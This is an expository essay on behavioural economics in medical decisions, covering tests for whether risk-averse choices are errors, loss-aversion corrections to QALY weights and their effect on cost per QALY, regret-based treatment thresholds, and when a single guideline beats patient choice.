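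In another test, participants who had not yet seen any tables rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. If low confidence is a sign of error, choices rated below 50 should be the least reliable. In those choices, people took the safer option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% in the rest, and the common ratio effect was reversed. By this test, people's preference for the safer option is sound, and they err when they depart from it.

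Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 new people why they had been less than fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that they couldn't know what they would get. Only 22% of the risky choices had a top-rated reason that implied a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, compared with 52% of the riskless choices. So low confidence in a gamble often reflects the possibility of bad luck.

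In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026), whose earlier work had used such ratings, disagree about what people meant. They repeated the survey with 206 people and found almost the same main reason, but added a question. In 74% of the answers from people who had rated not knowing the outcome highest, they said this made them unsure which option they preferred, and in 26% they said they didn't know how much they would get. The question offered only two answers, so some people will have picked one at random, which would pull the share toward 50% and makes 74% more impressive.

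This means the ratings can still measure doubt, but they can't identify mistakes, and Enke and Graeber don't claim that they can. They suggest that some departures are neither mistakes nor unusual preferences. A planner could help someone who knows exactly how much they dislike risk but can't do the sums. If someone doesn't know how much they dislike risk and chooses sensibly given that doubt, a planner with the same information could do no better. Many patients are in this second position, because they have to judge an illness they have never had.

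Pattern matching, the method Oprea used, takes a pattern in risky choices to be an error if it also appears in riskless ones. Here it seemed to work at first, but the match weakened when people understood that the riskless choices had no risk:

| | Chose the certain sum, risky | Common ratio effect, risky | Chose the plain sum, riskless | Common ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables only after all the choices | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
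| Table before each choice | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Reminder that the riskless choices had no risk | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Oprea's style of display, with a reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

Without errors, the last two columns would be 50% and 0. The risky choices hardly changed, apart from a smaller common ratio effect in the last row. When people filled in a table before choosing, 12% of the tables for riskless choices described a gamble. In those cases people chose the plain sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless choices. Most of the match therefore came from people who thought they were gambling and applied their usual attitude to risk.

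People who understood the riskless choices still slightly preferred amounts they didn't have to calculate. In another experiment, when the second option paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if they had to calculate only the first option's payoff, but 84% of the time if they had to calculate only the second's. They seem to have distrusted their own arithmetic, and that isn't evidence that their caution about real gambles was a mistake.

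The three tests give conflicting results because they measure different things. The table can detect only the errors the researcher thought to ask about. Confidence falls when the chosen option is risky, whether or not the choice is good. Pattern matching relies on similar behaviour having a similar cause, which was mostly not the case here.

Bernheim and colleagues have good evidence against the form of pattern matching they tested, but they didn't repeat Oprea's experiment. Their participants chose between two options, so careless answers pushed the results towards 50%, whereas Oprea asked for valuations, where careless answers produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Their result shows only that these tests can't identify caution as a mistake, so some caution may still be one.

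Several kinds of evidence together may distinguish mistakes from preferences better than any single test. Enke and Graeber think that discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future is a mistake in choices about money. People who show this pattern more strongly are less sure of their choices and change their answers more when asked again. They also make similar errors in problems that involve no delay, and they discount less consistently when the task is harder. Constant discounting gives the patient a stable plan, so there is more reason to call this departure an error than to call ordinary caution one.

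### Testing the vaccine patient

The misunderstanding test is most useful for the patient who fears the one-in-a-million reaction. A doctor could ask the patient how likely the reaction is, how likely the disease is without the vaccine, and how bad each would be. A patient who thinks the chance of a reaction is one in 1,000 believes it is ten times as likely as the disease. Refusing makes sense given that mistaken belief, so the choice is improvable and the doctor knows what to correct. A patient who gives all the right figures passes the test but may still not use them to decide. In the vaccine experiment by Fuławka and colleagues, many vaccine opponents seemed to ignore probabilities even after looking at them.

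Asking patients how confident they are would probably be a misleading test of whether their choice is a mistake. A patient who refuses the vaccine is likely to see refusing as the safe option and feel sure of it, while one who accepts may worry about the reaction and report less confidence. The test would then flag the people who chose the vaccine as mistaken. High confidence in refusing is also no evidence that refusing is right, since people often hold false beliefs confidently.

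To test for pattern matching, the doctor would need a riskless choice with the same numbers. The doctor could offer two bags of a million tickets each, where the patient pays the average price of all the tickets in the bag they choose. The first bag has one $10,000 ticket and the second has 100, and the rest are free, so the first bag costs one cent and the second costs a dollar. A patient who chose the second bag would clearly have trouble with the numbers or the instructions. But most people who refuse the vaccine would surely choose the first bag, and the doctor would learn only that arithmetic wasn't the reason they refused.

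The tickets leave out whatever made the patient refuse, such as dread of the reaction or the thought of having brought it on. All the experiments on these tests used money, where the riskless version has a right answer because everyone prefers more money. A riskless choice about health might ask whether a town should accept one vaccine injury to prevent 100 cases of the disease. Someone who said no might be confused, or might think it wrong to cause the injury, so the answer couldn't show that the refusal was an error. Suter and colleagues also found that people respond less to probability when the outcome is a side effect than when it is money, so results from experiments with money may not carry over to health.

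Inconsistency would be better evidence of a mistake, for example if the patient refuses on hearing that one person in a million has a severe reaction but accepts on hearing that 999,999 in a million don't. That alone doesn't show which choice is the mistake, and a patient who finds the two options nearly equal might switch for no particular reason. If the patient gives the right figures, refuses under both descriptions and is still afraid after talking it over, none of these methods can show that the refusal is a mistake. Wakker would still call it one if the fear amounts to giving the reaction more weight than its one-in-a-million probability warrants, but not if two weeks of worry really would outweigh the vaccine's benefit to the patient.

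## How patients' biases enter the value put on health

The calculation for the vaccine patient assumed that two weeks of worry would lower quality of life by 0.05. Health economists get numbers like this by asking people to make imaginary choices about illness and death, and they interpret the answers as if rational patients had given them. But people are loss averse and distort probabilities in these choices too. These biases can therefore change the weight an illness receives and how much a health service will pay to treat it.

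### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

The two main methods of finding a QALY weight both look for a pair of options that a person thinks are equally good.

In the standard gamble, the person imagines being blind for the rest of their life and being offered a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. The interviewer changes p until the person is indifferent between the treatment and blindness, and that p is the weight for blindness. Someone who would accept up to a 10% risk of death gives blindness a weight of 0.9.

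The time trade-off involves no risk. The interviewer offers a choice between ten years of blindness and a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. The weight is the number of healthy years divided by the number of years of blindness. If nine healthy years are as good as ten years of blindness, the weight is again 0.9.

The standard gamble formula is correct if the person maximises expected utility. The treatment is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and blindness is also worth p because the person finds them equally good. The time trade-off formula needs no assumption about risk, but it is correct only if every year of life counts the same, however far in the future. Ten blind years are then worth 10 × U, where U is the weight, and nine healthy years are worth 9, so U is 0.9 if the person finds the two equally good.

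If people met both sets of assumptions, the two methods would agree. In practice the standard gamble usually gives higher weights.

### How biases change the answers

Interviewers usually ask what people would give up to escape an illness, so people may well take life with the illness as their reference point. Suppose someone facing ten years of blindness is offered nine healthy years instead, and a blind year is worth U of a healthy one. Accepting means gaining 1 − U in each of the nine years and losing one blind year worth U. Without loss aversion, the person is indifferent when 9 × (1 − U) = U, which gives U = 0.9. If losses count double, the person is indifferent when 9 × (1 − U) = 2U, which gives U = 0.82. So a loss-averse person who values a blind year at 0.82 of a healthy one will insist on nine healthy years, and the economist will record 0.9.

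In general, if r is the weight from the simple formula and λ (lambda) is how many times as much losses count as gains, the corrected weight is:

U = r / (r + λ(1 − r))

The same formula works for the standard gamble if people use probabilities correctly, with p in place of r.

In the standard gamble, people also tend to overweight the small risk of death and underweight the large chance of a cure, so they want better odds before accepting. Replacing probabilities with decision weights changes the formula to w(p) / (w(p) + λw(1 − p)). With the median weights that Lipman and colleagues estimated for health, a 90% chance of a cure counts as 0.88 and a 10% risk of death as 0.13. A person who answers 90% therefore has a true weight for blindness of about 0.87 if they aren't loss averse, and 0.77 if losses count double.

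Discounting makes the weight from a time trade-off too low. The years people give up come at the end of life, and someone who cares less about distant years gives them up more easily. Suppose a person values nine healthy years the same as ten years in poor health. At a discount rate of 3% a year, nine healthy years are worth 0.913 of ten, so the true weight is 0.913 rather than 0.9.

In *Lessons Learned by (from?) an Economist Working in Medical Decision Making*, Wakker (2008) writes that people pay more attention to the unit they have to answer in. Someone answering in years focuses more on the years they lose, and someone answering in probabilities focuses more on the risk.

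| Bias | Standard gamble weight | Time trade-off weight |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Distorted probabilities | Too high | No effect |
| Attention to the unit of the answer | Too high | Too high |
| Discounting | No effect | Too low |

Wakker showed how large these effects can be in an experiment with 15 students. He first asked them what chance of 50 healthy years, with immediate death as the alternative, would be as good as 20 healthy years for certain. The average answer was 77%. Later he gave each student a gamble with the chance they had named, without telling them it was theirs, and asked how many healthy years for certain would be as good. A consistent person would say 20, but the average was 28.6. The experiment was small and informal, but no set of values could justify both answers.

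### Correcting the answers

Economists used to rely on expected utility both to decide what a patient should do and to interpret the answers that reveal the patient's utilities. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed keeping it only for the decision. Economists would first use prospect theory to correct the distortions in people's answers, then calculate expected utility from the corrected utilities. In their experiment, this removed the discrepancy between two methods of measuring utility that should have agreed. They suggested the correction for cases where an interviewer can't resolve the inconsistencies with the person directly.

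They took the sizes of the biases from earlier research, but people differ widely. Lipman and colleagues therefore measured the biases of each of their 97 students. The median student counted losses twice as much as gains, though 13% gave gains more weight than losses. The students imagined being healthy until 50 and then living with a disease until they died at 70. For a mild state, with slight trouble walking and doing usual activities, the average weights were:

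| | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.665 | 0.750 |
| Corrected for loss aversion only | 0.537 | 0.630 |
| Corrected for the value of extra and lost years only | 0.611 | – |
| Corrected for probability weighting only | – | 0.643 |
| Fully corrected | 0.492 | 0.506 |

The two methods gave significantly different weights before the correction but not after it. The third row is surprising because correcting for discounting should raise the time trade-off weight. But each additional lost year mattered less to these students than the one before, so they were reluctant to give up even the first few, and their uncorrected weights were too high.

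Students are a poor guide to what a country thinks about illness. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public using the same method as official studies. Composite time trade-off has a separate question for states that people think are worse than death. Respondents compare ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter, healthy life. If they consider seven healthy years equally good, the bad state's weight is (7 − 10) / 10 = −0.3.

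The median person again counted losses about twice as much as gains. People differed in how they valued distant years, but on average they hardly discounted them, so almost all of the drop in the weights after correction came from loss aversion. The interviewer also explained what the weights were for, showed people their own and let them make changes. Depending on the health state, 38% to 69% of people left the weight unchanged, and those who changed it mostly lowered it.

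| Health state | Interview answer | After reconsidering | Corrected, version A | Corrected, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight trouble with usual activities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Moderate trouble with self-care and usual activities, moderate anxiety or depression | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Severe pain, severe trouble with self-care and usual activities, and some other problems | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −1.88 |
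| The worst level of every problem | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

Versions A and B differ only in the reference point for states worse than death. Version A uses the whole scenario the interviewer describes, including the ten bad years, and version B uses ten years of healthy life. Nobody knows which one people use. For the worst state, the choice of reference point changes the weight far more than the biases seem to.

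### The effect on cost per QALY

Health agencies compare treatments by their cost per QALY gained. Suppose a £60,000 treatment cures the students' mild state for ten years. On the uncorrected time trade-off weight, it gains (1 − 0.665) × 10 = 3.35 QALYs, at about £17,900 each. On the corrected weight, it gains 5.08 QALYs, at about £11,800 each. On the uncorrected standard gamble weight, each QALY costs £24,000, so the choice of interview method changes the cost per QALY about as much as the correction does.

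The correction does not make every treatment look better. It lowered the value the same students gave to a worse state, with severe pain, from 0.390 to 0.279.

| What £60,000 buys for ten years | Cost per QALY, uncorrected | Cost per QALY, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for the mild state | £17,900 | £11,800 |
| Relief that turns the severe-pain state into the mild state | £21,800 | £28,200 |
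| Ten more years of life in the mild state | £9,000 | £12,200 |

The correction lowers the weight of every state except full health, which stays at 1, so it moves slight illness further from full health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, call this the "perfect health gap". Cures gain value as a result, while treatments that help without curing, or that keep people with a chronic illness or disability alive, can lose value. Full cures are probably rare, so the cure in the first row is the least typical of the three treatments.

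The correction changes the value of a cure proportionally most for the mildest conditions. In the Dutch interviews, it lowered the weight for slight trouble with usual activities only from 0.96 to 0.93, but this raised the yearly benefit of a cure from 0.04 to 0.07.

Whether the correction changes a decision depends on the agency's limit on cost per QALY. NICE (2025), the body that assesses medicines for the health service in England, announced a move to a limit of £25,000 to £35,000. With the students' weights, the cure is well under the limit both before and after correction. But the official Dutch weight for the same mild state is much higher, at 0.876, so the cure gains only 1.24 QALYs and costs about £48,400 for each, which is above the range. If we correct 0.876 for a loss aversion of 2, the weight falls to 0.78 and the cost per QALY to about £27,200, which is within the range. This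 is only an illustration, because it applies a median bias to a national average and a British limit to a Dutch weight, but the correction could plausibly change whether an agency approves a drug.

An agency that removed loss aversion from the weights could still decide to count it later. Lipman and colleagues argue that interviews should measure how people value health states, and that policy makers should account for attitudes to time and loss separately and openly. Agencies already do this with time when they discount future QALYs, and if the weights also contain people's own discounting, they discount twice. For losses, Lipman and colleagues suggest a premium for treatments that prevent a decline. A drug that stopped the mild state from turning into severe pain for ten years would gain 2.13 QALYs on the corrected weights. If the agency gave prevented losses double weight, the cost per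 QALY would fall from £28,200 to £14,100. People could still dispute whether the premium reflects an error or something patients care about, but the public could see it and argue about it.

### Are the corrected weights better?

The students' corrected weights look too low. A weight of 0.492 means that a person with slight trouble walking and doing usual activities would give up about half their remaining life to be rid of these problems. Few people with a slightly stiff hip would make that trade. The uncorrected weight of 0.665 is already far below the official 0.876, and the correction widens the gap.

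Agreement between the two methods isn't strong evidence that the correction worked. The correction lowers high weights towards the middle of the scale, and weights that crowd together there will look alike whatever people think of the illness. The agreement also depended on how the researchers did the correction. When they fitted standard curves to each student's answers instead of using the raw measurements, the two methods still gave different weights, 0.496 and 0.598.

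A more direct check is to ask people which weight fits their view. Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, did this with 66 students in Germany. For the same mild state, the average weight was 0.809 before correction and 0.587 after. Most students said the uncorrected weight fitted better, and the same was true for two worse states, though only for the mild state was the majority too large to put down to chance. They then set their own weights on a slider:

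| Health state | Uncorrected | Set by the students | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight trouble walking and with usual activities | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.587 |
| Moderate trouble walking, moderate pain | 0.733 | 0.631 | 0.481 |
| Moderate trouble walking, severe pain, other problems | 0.459 | 0.380 | 0.249 |

The students lowered their weights, as the correction predicts, but by much less than it predicts. Putting these averages into the formula gives a loss aversion between about 1.1 and 1.6, while Richelshagen and colleagues had measured a median of 3.8. The Dutch public's weights were also between the uncorrected and corrected weights for most health states.

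This could mean that the correction goes too far, or that people adjust too little because they start from a number the interviewer has just shown them. Some people may also have answered a different question, since the slider doesn't ask anyone to give up years of life. Even so, two studies have now found similar results, and it is hard to justify replacing people's answers with numbers that most of them reject. Richelshagen and colleagues advise against using the corrected weights in practice for now.

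The correction may go too far because it uses the wrong reference point. The formula treats the years of illness as what people already have, so every year they give up counts as a loss. In another experiment, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema found evidence that people instead compare the options with how long they expect to live. Participants gave up fewer years, and accepted less risk, when the lives on offer were shorter than they expected. People in the Dutch interviews expected to live for another 41 years on average, but the interviewer offered them ten. Some may have seen both options as large losses, which the formula can't represent.

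The formula also can't correct the answers of people who refuse to trade at all. In the Dutch interviews, 15% of answers gave a weight of 1, meaning the person wouldn't give up any time to avoid the illness. The formula leaves a weight of 1 unchanged, however loss averse the person is. Some of these people probably had religious objections to giving up life, and others may have thought the illness too mild to give up any time for.

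### Wakker's case for the simple formula

In 1989 Wakker told Lia Verhoef, a colleague who worked with radiotherapy patients, that her time trade-off formula was wrong because it ignored discounting, people's tendency to value distant years less. She declined to use his corrected formula because hers had worked well and she didn't know whether his would. Years later he decided she had been right. Discounting makes the time trade-off weight for a health state too low, while loss aversion and attention to the lost years make it too high, so correcting only for discounting would have removed the one error that offset the others. In the standard gamble, every error makes the weight too high, so none of them offsets another.

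The errors cancel only if they are similar in size. In the blindness example, discounting cancels a loss aversion of 2 only if the discount rate is about 14% a year. The median rate for health in Paris was 2.2%, and the Dutch public hardly discounted on average. At rates this low, discounting should offset only a small part of the effect of loss aversion.

Wakker's practical advice may still be right for another reason. The loss aversion in the formula comes from gambles over life and death, and people may be much less loss averse when they trade years without risk. That would explain why the students in Germany changed their time trade-off weights so little. Consistent with this, Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009) found in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility* that prospect theory predicted people's choices about risky treatments better than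 expected utility did, but not their choices about health over time. They concluded that nobody should use the standard gamble to value health.

Wakker would rather correct people's answers by talking to them than by formula. An interviewer could point out that 20 healthy years can't be as good as 28.6 and let the person work out which answer they meant. This takes longer, so a study would have fewer participants, but their answers would be better. Researchers also wouldn't have to decide for people which part of their answer was a mistake.

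### Whose values health agencies use

Official studies mostly use the time trade-off, without any correction. They describe health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, which covers walking, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme ones, giving 3,125 possible health states. Interviewers ask a sample of the public to value some of these states, and statisticians estimate the rest to produce a value set, or tariff, that gives every state a weight. In 2019 Lipman and colleagues reported that no country had adopted corrected weights, and that only one study, in Spain, had produced a corrected tariff.

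A new UK value set, which reflects the preferences of the population, came out on 24 March 2026 (Walker, *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*, 2026). NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt it, according to the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body (*NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026). When NICE tested the change on past decisions, life-extending medicines for conditions other than cancer mostly became more cost-effective. NICE accepts that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because treatments for them may become less cost-effective.

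When the weights go up, a year of life with an illness counts for more, and relieving the illness counts for less. Correcting for loss aversion would lower the weights and have the opposite effect. If the biases are as large as the formula implies, British policy has moved further from what people really value.

People who live with a condition tend to rate it higher than healthy people do when they imagine it, partly because they have adapted. Suppose that people with the mild state rated it at 0.95 instead of the Dutch public's 0.876. The £60,000 cure would then cost £120,000 per QALY instead of £48,400, while ten more years of life in that state would be worth 9.5 QALYs instead of 8.76. An agency that used patients' own ratings would therefore spend less on curing them and more on extending their lives.

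*Kahneman's legacy in health economics*, from the British research organisation the Office of Health Economics, lists Swedish value sets based on people's experience of their own health. The usual argument for asking the public instead is that they pay for the health service, and that healthy people who don't yet know which illness they will get are in a good position to decide what to insure against. This argument is unconvincing because healthy people are mostly guessing what the illnesses are like. In the Dutch interviews, 39% of people had no health problems.

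Asking patients instead of the public wouldn't remove the biases, because patients are loss averse too. But the correction assumes that people take life with the illness as their reference point, and someone who has been ill for years is more likely to do that, so the correction might work better on patients' answers than on the public's. Patients could also judge an illness from experience rather than fear. That seems a strong reason to use their weights when deciding whether to keep people with a disability alive. The case is weaker for cures, because someone who has adapted to an illness may have forgotten how much better it was to be well.

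## When to treat, and when a guideline should replace individual choice

With a weight for each state of health, guideline writers can work out who should have a treatment. A preventive pill may be well worth taking for someone with a 20% risk of illness and only a nuisance for someone with a 2% risk. The treatment threshold lies somewhere in between, at the risk where taking the pill and not taking it are equally good.

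### The treatment threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way of finding the threshold in 1975. Take the patient with the 5% risk. If the illness comes, treatment raises the patient's utility from 0.60 to 0.80, a benefit (B) of 0.20. If it doesn't come, treatment lowers utility from 1.00 to 0.98, a harm (H) of 0.02. If p is the probability of illness, treatment has the higher expected utility when

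p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when

p = H / (H + B) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20) = 9.1%

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Here the ratio is 10 to 1, so the threshold is one in 11, or 9.1%. This patient's risk is 5%, which is below the threshold, so the patient should watch and wait. The patient who dreaded the illness more, and rated it at 0.30 without treatment, has a benefit of 0.50 and a threshold of 3.8%, and so should take the treatment at the same 5% risk.

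Often a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for such cases. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. Suppose a harmless test is positive for 90% of the people who will fall ill and 10% of those who won't. For the patient with the 5% risk, a positive result raises the risk to 32% and a negative one lowers it to 0.6%, so the result decides the treatment. The same is true for anyone with a risk between about 1% and 47%. Outside that range, the result wouldn't change the decision. The range would be narrower if the test had risks.

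The formula gives absurd answers if the "disease" is the event that the treatment prevents. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with people who have had a blood clot in a vein and must decide whether to stay on a blood thinner. In a trial, 7.1% of those on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, so the drug prevented 81% of new clots. It also caused bleeding in an extra 4.8%. Someone who treats the new clot as the disease and the clots prevented as the benefit gets a threshold of 83%, because they have counted the 7.1% risk twice. They should instead compare clots prevented with bleeds caused. If the two are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the patient's risk of another clot is above 5.9%, because 81% of 5.9% is about 4.8%, the extra risk of bleeding. The running example doesn't have this problem,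 since 0.60 and 0.80 describe the patient's life once they have the illness, regardless of how likely they were to get it.

Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that once the formula includes patients' values, it agrees well with existing guidelines, which classify a 3% risk of another clot as low, 15% as intermediate and 30% as high. That reading is generous, because the guideline figures are risks over five years, the trial lasted 6 to 12 months, and two of the three figures are far outside the calculated range. The spread from 0.3% to 5.9% is the more useful result, because it means that a single cut-off will be wrong for many patients even if everyone agrees on the medical facts.

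### Which errors do harm

A patient who misjudges a risk is worse off only if the error leads to the wrong choice. With the utilities in the example, the expected utility of treatment minus that of watching is 0.22p − 0.02, where p is the patient's risk, so watching is better when the risk is below 9.1%. A patient who chooses wrongly loses expected utility equal to the size of this difference at their true risk.

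| True risk | Risk the patient acts on | Choice | Loss of expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Watch | 0 |
| 5% | 15% | Treat | 0.009 |
| 8.5% | 9.5% | Treat | 0.001 |
| 30% | 10% | Treat | 0 |
| 30% | 8% | Watch | 0.046 |

A patient with a 30% risk who thinks it is 10% still chooses correctly, because the same option is better at both risks. A small error can change the choice of a patient whose risk is 8.5%, but the options are so nearly equal for that patient that the mistake hardly matters.

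Decision weights work the same way. With the median weights that Lipman and colleagues found for lost years of life, a 6% risk counts as about 9%. A patient who knows the true risk but weights it this way will choose wrongly only if the true risk is between about 6% and 9%, and will then lose less than 0.007. (This leaves out diminishing sensitivity, which would narrow or shift the range.) So overweighting small risks, which psychologists have documented well, may do little harm in a decision like this one. A patient who ignores the risk altogether could lose much more.

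### Thresholds that include regret

Doctors seem to use thresholds very different from these. For tuberculosis drugs, the expected-utility threshold is about 3%, but Djulbegovic and colleagues report one of 20% to 60% when regret counts as well. In the regret model, the threshold formula stays the same, but B becomes the regret the doctor would feel after failing to treat a sick patient, and H the regret after treating a healthy one. A threshold of 20% then means that the doctor would regret a missed case four times as much as a needless course of drugs. At 60%, the doctor would regret the needless course one and a half times as much as the missed case. Measured by illness and death, missing a case is more than 30 times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

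Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, combine the two approaches. They start from the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and emotional and the other slow and analytical. In their model, the analytical side calculates expected utility, while the emotional side responds to whether an outcome is possible and takes no account of how likely it is. The doctor's choice is a weighted average of the two. If g is the weight on the emotional side, the threshold is

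[H + g / (2(1 − g)) × (felt harm − felt benefit)] / (H + B)

(They call the weight γ, but it is unrelated to the γ in the formula for decision weights.) If g is 0, this is the ordinary threshold. Suppose a doctor treating the patient in the example has a g of 0.5. If the doctor feels that the harm of treatment exceeds the benefit by 0.04, the threshold rises from 9.1% to 18%. If the doctor feels that the benefit exceeds the harm by 0.04, the threshold falls to zero, and the doctor treats everyone.

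Their main example is a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism), which kills about a quarter of untreated patients. Even with the highest bleeding risk they consider, blood thinners are worth giving once the probability of a clot passes 22%. They report that most experts advised treatment only above 95%. The model reproduces that advice if g is 0.77 and the doctor feels that harm exceeds benefit by 0.10. With the same feelings and a g of 0.78, the threshold rises above 100%, so the doctor never treats. With a g of 0.5, it is 44%. Because the threshold is so sensitive to g, which nobody has measured, the model can be made to fit almost any behaviour after the fact.

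### Do these thresholds predict what doctors do?

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) later tested the models by giving six written cases to 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians. Three cases were about a possible clot in the lungs and three about a leukaemia that might return. The cases stated the benefits and harms of treatment, which varied, and instructions before the first case gave the probability above which treatment was justified. The researchers measured regret with a pair of sliding scales, one for failing to treat and one for treating unnecessarily, a method from *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2010).

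The doctors responded to benefits and harms as any threshold model predicts. When the probability of a lung clot was 50%, 98% would treat in the standard case, but only 39% would when the harms were larger relative to the benefits. Treatment had the higher expected utility in all six cases, but the doctors declined it in about a third of their decisions. Arithmetic mistakes can't easily explain this, because the doctors had been told the recommended threshold and 71% said they understood decision analysis.

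| Threshold | Share of the 246 decisions it matched |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 68% |
| Regret | 76% |
| Dual-process | 85% |

The ranking is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers calculated two of the three thresholds from each doctor's own answers about the same patient, while the expected-utility threshold was the same for every doctor in a given case. They also calculated g from those answers, as the relative distance between the doctor's regret threshold and the expected-utility one. So the result shows little more than that doctors who would regret treating a patient tend not to treat that patient. The evidence would be stronger if regret measured in one set of cases predicted decisions in another.

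### Do they justify it?

In 2012, Djulbegovic and colleagues presented their threshold model primarily as an attempt to describe decisions, but they also suggested that intuition could limit the overtreatment they expected if doctors strictly followed expected utility. By 2017, Djulbegovic and colleagues were arguing that a regret-based threshold may be the rational one in some clinical situations, a position they call "normative pluralism". They also argued that insurers that pay doctors less for overusing or underusing care are relying on some theory of rational choice, and ought to say which.

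Hozo and Djulbegovic (2008), in *When Is Diagnostic Testing Inappropriate or Irrational?*, similarly defend doctors who order tests that do not maximise expected utility. Their idea of "acceptable regret", which they place within theories of bounded rationality, is that people can accept some loss without regretting it.

The argument is strongest when regret reflects a harm the calculation left out, such as the cost of tuberculosis drugs. But the remedy then is to add that harm to H, which still gives an expected-utility threshold. Regret that adds no information about the patient is a poor guide. Djulbegovic and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which doctors who had a patient die during watchful waiting for a small aneurysm (a bulge in the main artery) chose earlier surgery for the next patient, even against guidelines, although the first death was almost no evidence about the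 new patient's risk.

The embolism example is worse, because a threshold of 95% implies that treating a patient without a clot is 19 times as bad as failing to treat one who has it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 90% probability of a clot and no further test is available. Giving them blood thinners would save about 16 and cause life-threatening bleeding in at most 5. Even if every bleed were fatal, withholding the drug because 90% is below the threshold would result in more than 10 additional deaths. Patients who understood this would not want the doctor's regret to determine their treatment.

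In most of this research, a doctor chooses for the patient, so the doctor's interests can also affect the threshold. DeKay and Asch (1998), in *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?*, add the risk of a malpractice claim to the threshold formula. A doctor who fears being sued may then order more tests and still be rational, judged by the doctor's own utilities. Including the doctor's interests can make a threshold predict the doctor's behaviour very well, but a threshold that predicts it better may reflect the patient's wishes less.

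### One rule for patients who differ

Guideline writers know only a few facts about each patient, so even if a treatment threshold uses the patient's own values, they may apply it in the same way to patients with different risks. Patients and their doctors may know more, but they can still choose badly.

Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, work out when imposing one option on everybody is better than letting people choose. The loss from free choice, compared with everyone choosing perfectly, is how often people choose wrongly multiplied by how much is lost with each error, added up over the population. They criticise behavioural economists for mostly measuring how often people err and ignoring the size of the loss. In the framing experiment about saving lives, for example, both options save 200 people out of 600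 on average. Changing the wording changes many people's choices, but this causes no loss if all that matters is the expected number of survivors.

Suppose guideline writers can't distinguish between two groups of patients, all with the utilities in the running example.

| | Lower-risk patients | Higher-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 60% | 40% |
| Risk of illness | 3% | 13% |
| Expected utility of watching | 0.9880 | 0.9480 |
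| Expected utility of treatment | 0.9746 | 0.9566 |
| Better option | Watch | Treat |
| Cost of choosing the other option | 0.0134 | 0.0086 |

The average risk is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 13% = 7%, which is below 9.1%, so the best single rule is for everyone to watch. This rule is wrong for the higher-risk patients, which makes the average loss 0.4 × 0.0086 = 0.0034. Under free choice, if a share e of each group chooses wrongly, the average loss is e × (0.6 × 0.0134 + 0.4 × 0.0086) = e × 0.0115. The two losses are equal when e is 30%, so free choice does better only if patients pick their better option more than about 70% of the time.

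Patients who tossed a coin would do worse than the guideline. Manski and Sheshinski prove more generally that if people's choices are unrelated to what is best for them, the best single rule is at least as good as free choice. But 70% accuracy isn't a very high bar, since patients would reach it if 40% of them chose perfectly and the rest tossed a coin. If only 10% of patients were in the higher-risk group, the guideline would be wrong for fewer people, and free choice would need about 93% accuracy to match it.

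The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. If all patients know their own risk but overweight it as strongly as people did in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, they weigh 3% as about 8% and 13% as about 20%. Both weights are on the correct side of 9.1%, so everyone chooses correctly and free choice beats the guideline. If everyone instead believes their risk is half its true size, everyone watches, and free choice gives the same result as the guideline. Free choice does worse when patients greatly overestimate their risk. If they all think it is four times its true size, they all take the treatment, and their average loss of 0.0080 is more than twice the guideline's.

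The example also assumes that everyone has the same values, which favours the guideline. A patient who rates the untreated illness at 0.30 and has the average risk of 7% would lose 0.016 by following the guideline, more than the loss from either error in the table.

With more than two options, the planner must also decide which to offer. The best menu does not always grow as people choose more accurately. Manski and Sheshinski construct an example with three people and three options in which an option is worth offering to very poor choosers, worth removing for better ones and worth restoring for people who choose well. The middle group chooses well enough to benefit from having a choice but is still easily distracted by a second-best option.

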